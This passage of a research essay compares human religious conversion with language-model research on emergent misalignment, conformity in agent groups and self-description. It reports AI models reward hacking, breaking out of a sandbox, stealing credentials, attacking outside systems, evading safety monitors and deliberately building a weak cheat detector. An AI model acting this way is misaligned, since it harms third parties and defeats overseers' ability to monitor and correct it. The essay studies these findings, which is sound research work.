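Other attempts had weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried the experiment on open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found only some misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating that did not lead to gross misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage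 oversight, but not broadly malicious.

Inoculation gives the strongest evidence about what the model learned from cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was allowed. It still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, as Dubiński and colleagues report. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that stern warnings against cheating had the opposite effect. Unlike a model that cheats despite a warning, a model that cheats with permission is not behaving like a rule-breaker.

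Permission did not change how much reward a cheat earned. If the broader misalignment had come simply from a new desire for reward, permission should have made much less difference. Most of the misalignment more likely came from what cheating implied about the assistant's character. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models, so this inference depends on Anthropic's result and the replication by Jose and Stastny.

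Jose and Stastny also tried to change what cheating implied before the model learned to cheat. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of cheating when asked, and defended that view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its stated approval of cheating did not protect it in the way that a sentence permitting cheating during training had. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behavior that they were meant to break.

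### Whether any of it is a goal

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that some philosophers use "misalignment" for a fault in an agent's goals and others for a fault in its behavior, so the word can obscure whether a model's goals have changed. Tests for emergent misalignment score answers and actions, and a high score does not establish that a model pursues one outcome across situations and works around obstacles to reach it.

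The strongest evidence that the model has a new goal is that training it on code also changes its answers about medicine and politics. But the bad answers do not obviously serve any single outcome. Praising Nazis in one conversation does nothing to help a bank robbery in another. The answers are similar in that a villain might give any of them. A model whose goal was to harm people might give excellent medical advice for a while to gain their trust, and none of the experiments that trained models on bad examples tested for this.

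The models trained on bad examples do poorly on consistency. Apart from the fishing trips and Python strings, their misalignment varies from one ordinary question to the next. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, average harmlessness scores for different questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100.

The stated aims of Anthropic's cheating model were also inconsistent. In one sample of its reasoning, reported by The Decoder, its stated true objective was to hack Anthropic's servers, while in another, reported by IBTimes UK, it was to maximize reward. Unless the samples come from differently trained versions, the model may have been making up a secret goal, as Claude Opus 4 did with its paperclips. Human converts, by contrast, can usually name their cause and would name the same one the next day.

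A later experiment produced something much closer to a goal. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's larger models, on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get hold of an answer key. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The checkpoint they started training from never made an unauthorized attack.

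In one simulation, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking an outside company and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target appeared to be real and attacked it anyway. A fixed habit of editing test files would not produce this behavior. The model used different means in different situations, some of them long and difficult, and it kept returning to the score in its reasoning. It seemed aligned when there was no clear grader or nothing to gain by misbehaving.

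A model that wants a high score has no reason to misbehave when nobody is keeping score, so a desire for reward predicts Hacker-Opus's good behavior without a grader. This behavior is not inconsistent in the way the fishing-trip model's was. In graded tasks, Hacker-Opus therefore meets most of the definition of having a goal, though the exact content of the goal is less certain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

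The goal also seems to have been short-term. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. The model in the 2025 study may have had a longer-term goal. According to a summary cited by IBTimes UK, that model was asked to build a detector for cheating and deliberately built a weak one because a good one might stop it from cheating in future. If the account is right, the model's choice to do one task badly so that it could cheat on later ones is the closest example in this research of a sacrifice for a cause.

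Converts sacrifice careers, money and old friends for years, and they may go on doing so when nobody is watching. Many later leave, but that doesn't prove they never had the new goal. For the same reason, a model that recovers after fine-tuning on 200 examples may have had a new goal until then. Fine-tuning acts directly on a network's parameters, while an argument with a skeptical relative does nothing comparable to a person.

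Misalignment that survives retraining can also wrongly suggest that a model's goals have changed. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training, it behaved well in conversation, but up to 70% of its misalignment remained in tests where it acted on its own with software tools. The safety training used prompts that resembled conversation, so the misalignment may have survived because the training didn't cover situations like those in the tests. Better evidence of a commitment like a convert's would be that the model tried to avoid or undermine retraining in a situation that did not prompt it to play a villain.

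Researchers already have methods for studying whether a goal persists over a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) instructed AI agents to invest so as to reduce emissions and then, partway through, to maximize profit. Some agents followed the new instruction when investing new money, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. Those goals came from a prompt. None of the experiments on emergent misalignment applied such a test to a goal acquired in training, by letting the model make slow progress towards an outcome and then blocking the model's usual way of reaching it.

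We also don't know how quickly Hacker-Opus changed. Its attacks show that the finished model differs greatly from the starting checkpoint, but not whether reward-seeking spread through its behavior in a few training steps or over the whole run. Running the same simulations on intermediate checkpoints would show whether stealing credentials, evading monitors and pleasing graders appeared together or one after another.

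It is harder to test whether a model would give up reward for something else it wants, because almost everything Hacker-Opus did was an attempt to earn the reward its training had taught it to seek. Researchers would have to offer a model a higher score for giving up some other outcome it seemed to want, and see whether it refused. They would also have to repeat the offer in settings that had nothing in common with its training examples, since a character that depends on a cue may refuse in one conversation and accept in the next.

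## Whether social groups have a counterpart in training or use

A convert's new friends help sustain the commitment by sharing it, talking about it constantly and reassuring anyone who begins to doubt. A language model that takes on a new persona has no equally obvious source of support. If a network has no counterpart to social groups, it may lack one of the main causes of human conversion.

### Seven conditions from one small movement

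Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, observed a small religious movement on the American West Coast from early 1962 to mid-1963. It was the early Unification Church, which they disguised as the "Divine Precepts", and its members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark counted 21 converts and had full information on 15 of them. From these cases they drew seven conditions for conversion:

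1. The person feels acute tension over a long period.
2. They look for religious solutions to their problems, and not psychiatric or political ones.
3. They find ordinary churches inadequate and come to see themselves as a religious seeker.
4. They meet the movement at a turning point, such as a recent move or a failed business.
5. They form an emotional bond with at least one member, or already have one.
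6. They have no close ties outside the movement, or those ties do not hold them back.
7. They spend time with members every day.

Lofland and Stark thought that all seven conditions were necessary and together sufficient. The first six produced what they called a verbal convert, who sincerely professed the beliefs but did little about them. The seventh was also needed to produce a total convert, who gave the movement their time and money. A verbal convert resembles a model whose stated opinions have changed, while a total convert has undergone something closer to a goal reorganization.

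The early conversions spread through friendships. Miss Lee, a missionary from Korea, first won over a housewife called Bertha, then two of Bertha's neighbors, one neighbor's husband and his workmate. For many months all five professed belief but did little more. They became total converts only after Miss Lee moved to within a few dozen yards of Bertha's home. It took 11 months to persuade another woman to move into the movement's communal house. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

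Affection often came before belief. Lester, a graduate student, turned his life over to Miss Lee for some weeks while he still had intellectual objections to her teaching. Affection could also lead people to leave. A newly married student became attached to Lester and Miss Lee, but his wife was embarrassed by the meetings. One night he announced in tears that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He stopped believing it only months later.

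### How the conditions fared elsewhere

Karlenzig calls this the most often cited model in research on conversion, and several researchers have tested it. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980), Snow and Phillips studied Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted to a sacred scroll and recruited others to do the same. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half. They also interviewed 15 core members and analyzed 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail for the percentages below. Greil and Rudy later compared ten case studies, including Snow and Phillips's and an updated account of the Unification Church.

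| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting tension | Not necessary | Rejected as unreliable |
| Religious approach to problems | 22% of converts | Rejected as uninformative |
| Seekership | 22% of converts | 6 of 10 |
| Turning point | Possible in 72%, but hard to define | Rejected as unreliable |
| Bond with a member | Essential | 8 of 10 |
| Weak outside ties | Not necessary | 6 of 10 |
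| Intensive interaction | Essential | 9 or 10 of 10 |

Greil and Rudy rejected tension and turning points partly because the evidence for them came from converts' memories. They also thought it unsurprising that people join movements whose ideas already make sense to them. Only bonds and intensive interaction seemed indispensable. (They write that intensive interaction was present in all ten groups, but their own summary lists no evidence for the Mormons.)

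Outside ties mattered mainly in groups that demanded a new way of life and that outsiders distrusted. Members of Nichiren Shoshu lived at home and kept their jobs, and the movement urged them to cultivate friends and relatives as future recruits. Some got on better with their families after joining, because they had learned to blame themselves for quarrels.

The evidence for bonds is weaker than "indispensable" suggests. The two groups without them were the Mormons and a UFO cult. Greil and Rudy discount the Mormons because they doubt the recruits had really converted, and they explain the UFO cult by saying that its structure and beliefs discouraged close ties. Both points are reasonable, but if researchers can explain away every exception, no group could count against the claim. By Greil and Rudy's own classification, bonds were present in all five groups whose recruits had mostly converted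 and in three of the five whose recruits had mostly made a milder change. If bonds were unrelated to conversion, both exceptions would still fall among the milder cases 22% of the time.

Ten is also a small number of cases, and treating each group as a single case hides differences among its members. In one fundamentalist community, only about half of the recruits had changed their behavior drastically. More seriously, few researchers compared converts with people who encountered the same movement but didn't join. Friends or relatives recruited 82% of the Nichiren Shoshu members with usable testimonies, but most people may hear about such movements from friends whether or not they join. Greil and Rudy do cite one useful comparison, which found that people who joined the Unification Church had fewer outside affiliations than those who considered joining but didn't.

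The best evidence that the group itself had an effect is the timing in Lofland and Stark's cases. Bertha and her neighbors had already met Miss Lee and accepted the teaching, and they presumably still had most of their old problems. But they began seeing her more often just before they gave up their money and time. Five people are too few to establish a general rule, and Miss Lee might not have moved in with them if they had not already been growing more committed. Still, this sequence is what one would expect if daily contact leads people who already accept a teaching to organize their lives around it.

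### What a group contributes

Affection gives people a reason to keep listening to ideas they would otherwise dismiss. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". New friends also give approval, which people find innately rewarding if Byrnes is right.

A group can weaken the influence of people who disagree, either by keeping recruits away from them or by changing how recruits interpret the disagreement. One new convert, a soldier in Oklahoma, wrote to his family about the movement, and his mother called him a fanatic. He was hurt at first, but then decided that he was sharing a little of the rejection that other members and their "beloved Master" had suffered, which gave him a reason to stay.

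Groups also organize practice. Nichiren Shoshu held discussion meetings four evenings a week and assigned each new member a junior leader, usually the person who had recruited them. The leader answered questions, visited the member at home to help with chanting, and took them out to recruit strangers. New members therefore repeated the movement's ideas to other people while still learning them.

Finally, a group can make leaving hard. Converts to the Divine Precepts usually lived together and paid their wages into a common treasury, so anyone who left could lose a home, an income and most of their friends at once. This is an inference from how the members lived, because Lofland and Stark did not study people who left.

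These effects strengthen one another. Someone whose friends are all believers hears fewer objections, practices more and has more to lose by leaving. A counterpart in a network would have to include some of this feedback, because feedback allows a commitment to sustain itself after the initial persuasion ends.

### Raters, training data and other models

Human raters look like an obvious counterpart to social groups. When people choose the better answers for preference optimization, training on their choices changes the network's parameters, so their approval can have lasting effects.

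Raters approve of an answer after the model has given it, whereas members of the Divine Precepts gave affection to people who still disagreed with them and only later came to agree. A model also cannot seek out raters who share its views or avoid those who do not, so a disposition that raters strengthen can secure their future approval only by producing more of the same answers. Some training has no rater to please. For most of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the answer treated as better was the one from the stronger model.

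A narrow fine-tuning set is closer to the isolation of a communal house, since every example pushes the model in the same direction. Ordinary conversations mixed into the data might act like friends outside the movement. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, such conversations limited where the new behavior appeared but did not remove it. Unlike a social group, a data set does not respond to doubts, and nothing the model does can change which examples come next.

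Training several models together could provide more of the missing feedback. Suppose each model were rewarded for agreeing with the others while all of them were learning. A position held by a small initial majority would earn more reward, so more models would adopt it, and training would change every model's parameters accordingly. This would resemble a movement more than a panel of raters does. The outcome would also be unintended if the developers had wanted only cooperation and the models had settled on a shared aim as a way to achieve it.

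The experiments on social influence among language models have not changed the models' parameters. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, had one copy of a small Llama model play a person based on details from a respondent to an American social survey. Another copy tried to make that person's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation, using tactics such as emotional support, flattery and criticism of opponents. Every five turns, the researchers asked the first copy how much the belief mattered to it, how much money it would give and whether it would go to war.

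All the tactics produced more extreme answers than a neutral discussion of the same belief, and the effect was larger when the character already cared about the belief. Neither emotional support nor flattery consistently had a larger effect than the other tactics. Criticizing opponents, for example, produced the largest commitments of time and the greatest acceptance of violence. This suggests that affection did not have the special role in these conversations that it seems to have for converts.

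The stated commitments are hard to take at face value, because the beliefs that mattered to the characters included the benefits of time outdoors, which few people would fight for. Seckin and colleagues argue that the model was not merely giving higher numbers as the conversation went on, because its answers about a related belief also rose while those about an unimportant one stayed low. But the related belief was often about nearly the same subject, such as fresh air, so an enthusiastic character would naturally endorse both. The researchers tested the model only during the conversation, which did not change its parameters.

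When a model changes during a conversation with another model, the other model may not be the cause. Korpman found that Claude used far more spiritual language in monologues than in conversations between two copies.

### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

Large groups of agents can change suddenly and stay changed. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most were political, but a few were trivial, such as pizza or pasta. In the main experiments, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent did not see its own previous opinion and had no memory of earlier steps.

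For almost all the models and opinions, one formula described the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here *m* is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. The model's own bias, *h*, is positive if the model leans towards the first opinion. The strength of conformity is β, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

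Because *h* is added to *m*, bias and majority pressure are directly comparable. In a group of 50, a bias of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as five others switching to its preferred opinion. The group stops changing, apart from chance fluctuations, when the average choice matches the existing balance:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

When conformity is weak or bias is strong, this equation has only one solution, and the group always ends up with the opinion the model prefers. When conformity is strong enough, there is a second stable solution in which most agents hold the other opinion. Such a state can exist only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is smaller than

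*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 2, the first term is about 0.71 and the second about 0.44, so the limit is about 0.27.

A bias of 0.2 is below this limit. If more than about 36 of the 50 agents start with the opinion the model disfavors, the group will tend to settle with about 47 of them holding it. If fewer do, the group will drift back until almost all hold the favored opinion. A bias of 0.3 is above the limit, so the group will drift back even if all 50 start with the disfavored opinion. Stronger conformity raises the limit, to about 0.43 when β is 3.

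Real models behaved in both ways. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B leaned towards gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. They moved to that position from an even split, but when 90% of them started with the opposite position, the group nearly always stayed there. On energy, the copies always returned to preferring renewables over fossil fuels. Gemma could get stuck on the side it disfavored in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so these proportions might differ for agents that reason before answering.

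The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. When 35 of them joined the 50 Gemma agents and argued against gender self-identification, the group changed sides and did not change back after they left. On energy, 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present. In another experiment, the researchers gradually raised the number of stubborn agents. The majority kept its opinion until the number reached a threshold, then switched abruptly.

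In the theory, the threshold can also depend heavily on the direction of change. If β is 2 and the bias is 0.2, about 20 stubborn agents are needed to push a group of 50 away from its preferred opinion. Once the group is stuck there, two or three stubborn agents on the other side are enough to bring it back. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Indirect tipping*, among agents that remembered their recent exchanges and had to agree on a word. For one pair of words, they calculated that a committed 3% could switch a large population of DeepSeek agents from one word to the other, while the reverse switch would take more than 63%.

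Sudden conversions are striking partly because they are abrupt and persist after the pressure ends. In these populations of agents, both features belong to the group rather than to the individual agent. Each agent responds to the majority along the same smooth curve before and after the change, and the change lasts because every agent keeps reading a list that the others have filled in. A human convert who moves to another city can keep the new beliefs, at least for a while, but an agent that left the group and restarted with an empty prompt would have only its original bias.

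Even the group's change is only a change of stated opinion. The agents did not have to give anything up for it, act on it or defend it to a skeptical friend. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned whenever it settles against its own bias, a definition that could apply to a preference for tea over coffee. Flint and colleagues cite a more worrying case, in which agents meant to run in isolation found a shared channel and converged within days on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. That is closer to a shared goal, though the common plan could disappear once the agents lost the channel.

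### Overwork and notes to a successor

A smaller change did pass from one agent to another. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Nguyen and Imas (2026) gave agents the role of "Worker C" on a team of four and asked them to summarize a technical document. For half the agents, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. For the rest, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was, and whether weak performers risked being shut down and replaced. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each ending with a survey of political attitudes.

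Agents that had done the grinding work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and especially to agree that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were small, about 2 to 5% on a scale from 1 to 7. They were largest in Claude, which also became more favorable to labor unions and redistribution. Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference. For converts, by contrast, relationships seem to matter more than almost anything else, although a few curt messages from a manager are a very weak imitation of a relationship.

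In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote short notes to future instances of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents received these notes and did the easy version of the work. Those whose predecessors had been overworked gave more radical answers, even though their own manager had treated them well. The notes mostly described the working conditions and seldom mentioned politics. One agent told its reader to remember "the feeling of having no voice".

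Hall and colleagues suggest that the agents were taking on the persona of someone in a bad job, which would explain why a description of the job was enough to pass on the politics. They also saw signs that some agents knew they were in a study. Both explanations make the result less like a conversion, but the handover still matters because many agents already keep notes on what they have learned for later sessions, and the people who run them may never read those notes.

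An attitude can pass from one agent to the next and still fade over later handovers. If each agent took up half of the shift in its predecessor's attitudes and then wrote a note reflecting what remained, only about 3% of the original shift would be left after five handovers. The attitude would last only if each agent recovered nearly all of the shift from the note, or if something in its own work renewed it. Hall and colleagues tested one handover and chose which notes the new agents received, so their experiment doesn't show whether the attitude would last.

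The populations that De Marzo and colleagues studied changed abruptly and almost completely, but no agent kept the change outside the group. Hall and colleagues' agents did pass something on, but the effect was slight and also depended on text in the prompt. Neither experiment gave agents social bonds they could lose or a penalty for changing position, and neither changed their parameters. The experiments show that networks have a counterpart to conformity, which is part of how a movement influences its recruits, but they are weak evidence that a network would reorganize its goals as a convert does.

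### Memory, choice and transcripts

Persistent memory would make agents more like converts, particularly if they could decide what to keep. An agent that recorded only the arguments for its new position would reread them at the start of every task. If it could also choose which agents to work with, it might come to prefer those that agreed with it. Its memory and the other agents would then reinforce each other's influence, as memory and company do in a communal house. An agent that left the group could also lose access to tools or information if the others shared them only with those that agreed.

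Training agents on their own transcripts would go further, because it would change the model's parameters. The group with β at 2 and a bias of 0.2 has become stuck on the opinion it disfavors, but in an evenly divided group, one of its agents would still choose its preferred opinion 69% of the time. If developers trained the model on transcripts in which nearly everyone supported the other side, its bias might shift, say to −0.1. The same agent would then choose its old preference only 40% of the time, and a new group would move towards the other side without pressure from anyone. Developers would have unintentionally turned an accident of one group's history into a disposition of the model.

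To test this directly, researchers could use stubborn agents to tip one population, leave an identical population alone, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the transcripts from each. They could then question each copy by itself and give it tasks that the opinion could affect. If only the copy trained on the tipped population's transcripts held the opinion, and it found other ways to act on it when researchers blocked its first attempt, the group would have given the model something much more like a goal. If that copy then filled its notes with reasons to keep the goal, or avoided agents that disagreed, it would be helping to preserve the goal as converts do.

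## Whether self-narrative and identity have a counterpart

A convert who moves away from the group still has a story about the change, usually of a troubled life, a discovery and a better life since. If telling the story helps keep the person committed, a network would need a counterpart to it to change the way a convert does. Language models can generate fluent descriptions of themselves, but they usually have no memory of what they were like before their goals changed.

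### The retold past

During his time in Nichiren Shoshu, Snow noticed that some members talked about their lives differently from others. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) proposed identifying converts by how they talk rather than by membership or a dramatic public declaration. One mark of converts' talk is biographical reconstruction, in which they discard parts of their past, reinterpret others and connect them in new ways. A married couple said they had thought they were happy together, but had since found many barriers between them. A 16-year-old who used to think about weekends, her boyfriend and getting high now thought she had been "really a bum".

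Converts also tend to settle on one explanation for everything. Nichiren Shoshu members who had blamed their parents, school or society came to blame themselves, while recruits to political movements often shift the blame from themselves to the system. Arthur Koestler, recalling how he became a communist in 1931, wrote that there was now "an answer to every question".

The new identity then spreads to activities that had nothing to do with it. One Nichiren Shoshu member once thought tennis seemed like a joke beside other people's troubles, but after taking up chanting felt they were "playing for world peace". This sounds like a reorganization of goals, though the player may have played the same way as before and only described it differently. A born-again Christian who turned down a $400,000 professional basketball contract to play for an evangelical team is better evidence of a new goal,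 because he gave something up for it.

Converts tell these stories from a standpoint that the conversion produced, so the stories are weak evidence of what caused it. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur to explain the problem. A narrator already knows the ending and selects events that lead to it. The same person applying for a job or a divorce would choose different events from the same life. Most stories also need some trouble at the start, hints of what is to come and a moment when everything becomes clear, and almost everyone has had frustrations that could serve as the opening. Lofland and Stark's converts reported lasting tension, a religious approach to their problems and a turning point, which a well-made story would contain whether or not those things caused the conversion.

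Snow and Machalek often heard exaggeration and even invention in members' accounts, although they did not think the members meant to deceive anyone. Group custom also shapes the accounts. Jehovah's Witnesses describe a slow, measured recognition of the truth, while Lofland and Stark's converts described sudden change. Neo-pagans tend to say they were always this way, though most had previously practiced another religion. Some human conversions may therefore be recorded as sudden partly because the group expects converts to describe them that way.

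McKinnon's argument still allows researchers to learn something about causes. Later studies have largely confirmed, for example, that most converts knew someone in the group before they converted. But a convert's memory of inner turmoil is much less trustworthy evidence than a friendship others could see.

### Whether the story does anything

The story may be only a by-product of changes caused by friends and daily practice, which the person then explains in whatever terms the group provides. The differences between groups' stories fit this reading, and so does an episode from 18th-century England. John Wesley, the principal founder of Methodism, organized the people his sermons had moved into small societies for instruction and encouragement. George Whitefield mostly just preached, and near the end of his life he called his own followers "a rope of sand". If Whitefield was right, announcing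 that one had changed did little to make the change last. But a comparison of two preachers is not an experiment, and a declaration made on one emotional evening is much less than a story someone tells for years.

Peter Stromberg, whose work McKinnon discusses, argues that converts make and maintain their new selves partly by telling the story of their conversion. Someone who has told family, friends and strangers that their old life was worthless would plausibly be embarrassed to return to it. The story may also prepare the convert to see later doubts as the old self coming back. Nichiren Shoshu leaders told members to regard themselves as representatives of the movement at work, at home and at school, which would have given each member a reputation to protect.

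There is little direct evidence for this second reading. Testing it directly would require comparing similar converts who did and did not tell their stories regularly, and McKinnon cites no such comparison. Researchers can run something close to that experiment on a network by writing a description, training the network on it and seeing whether its behavior changes.

### Models that act on descriptions

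In an early version of the experiment, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023, *Taken out of context*) fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked GPT-3 to respond as each chatbot. Training on 300 copies of the same description had no clear effect, but 300 paraphrases raised the average success rate to 17%, compared with about 2% for a model without this training.

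A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to write film reviews. A cheerful review earned up to 1 point, and writing in German earned another 10, though the prompt was in English and did not mention German. Models that had read the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. Models that had read everything except those descriptions never found the bonus. After training, the first group also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot. The descriptions led the models to try German, and reward then made it a habit that no longer depended on the descriptions. Similarly, a story could help start an abrupt change without being needed to sustain it.

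Pangolin was a character the model played only when asked. A 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues came closer to self-description. Marks and colleagues report that Hua's team trained a model, Llama Nemotron, on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then began adding type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This habit serves no obvious goal, but the model learned it from statements about itself, not from examples of the behavior.

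In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also learn how to behave from writing about AI in general. They pretrained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and lectures, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems made high-stakes decisions, well for one model and badly for the other. Each model was then asked, as an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to its own values.

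| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most informative result because no synthetic documents covered those scenarios, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The effect also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included the aligned examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model whose earlier training used only ordinary text.

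Bad examples had much less effect. They made no difference in scenarios they did not cover, and after post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training. They found that their aligned examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. All these results come from written choices between two options, because the models were too small to test as agents.

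The aligned examples worked almost as well when they were added late. In one version, Tice and colleagues included them only in a final billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the model's training data. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. Late changes to the training data about AI can therefore greatly affect a model's answers.

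### Training a character from a constitution

Some companies now deliberately write descriptions of their models. Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training* that in late 2025 Claude models began to mention a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. A researcher extracted long passages of it from one of the models, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The document explains who Claude should be and why, whereas the company's 2022 constitution was a list of principles for judging answers.

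Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of this kind of training. They gave three small models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Each character had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. In the first stage, a stronger model read the constitution and wrote answers in character, and preference optimization made these more likely than the smaller model's usual answers. In the second stage, the smaller model generated 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a long encyclopedia-style biography of its character and values, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on this text.

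To test how firmly the character held, they let the original model give an ordinary first answer, asked "Tell me more" and had the trained model continue. They then used a classifier to identify the character from the continuation. The classifier's score, where 1 means no mistakes, was higher after the second stage in all three models.

| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
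| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Stromberg's view would predict this, since the model returned more reliably to its character after it produced an account of itself and was trained on that account. But the second stage also gave the model 12,000 more pieces of writing in that character's voice. Training on the same amount of in-character conversation about cooking might have worked just as well, but Maiya and colleagues did not test this. Their classifier also measured the style of the answers more than the model's aims.

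A description can also change what a model says about an act without controlling how the act affects the model. For example, Jose and Stastny's invented documents made a model approve of cheating but did not protect it from wider misalignment.

### What models can report about themselves

A model's conduct can also influence how it describes itself. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky decisions without telling them that they were learning to do so. When asked how they chose between lotteries, the models could answer "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds that a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". In these cases the disposition came before the description, which fits the by-product reading.

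These descriptions do not amount to a life story. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that adding a single direction to a network's internal activity could reproduce nearly all of fine-tuning's effect on such descriptions. They also found that different tasks had independent representations. These models had something more like a separate label for each habit than a convert's single account of work, marriage and tennis.

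A model's description of itself can also change when its behavior changes broadly, and shift back when that change is reversed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and then on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the models' worst responses rose from 0.07 to 0.71 and fell back to 0.43. The models' average rating of their own harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.62 and fell back to 0.14. Versions trained on insecure code and then on secure code showed smaller changes in the same directions.

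The trivia result may have a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself evil because "good" is the expected answer. This would explain the models trained on insecure code less easily, but their ratings moved much less. In the trivia models, the second round of training also repaired the self-ratings more than the behavior, mainly because the two smaller models remained fairly harmful. Anyone relying on those models' self-ratings would have thought the problem was nearly gone.

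On more ordinary questions, models are poor at predicting their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do such things as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a rule. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between a model's predictions and its behavior in different situations averaged only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the model was given the exact test questions. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves worked better, at 0.35. The most powerful models in the study were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering its estimates of harmful behavior by about 15 percentage points.

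These findings can all be true, because heavy training in one direction may produce a trait that a model can report, even if it can't report its milder tendencies. Similarly, a person may know that they have joined a church but be unable to predict how often they will lose their temper.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at some narrow predictions, but the fine-tuning also changed their behavior, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Fine-tuning on almost anything can change behavior, so this does not show that the models changed in order to match their records.

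### Which self a model has

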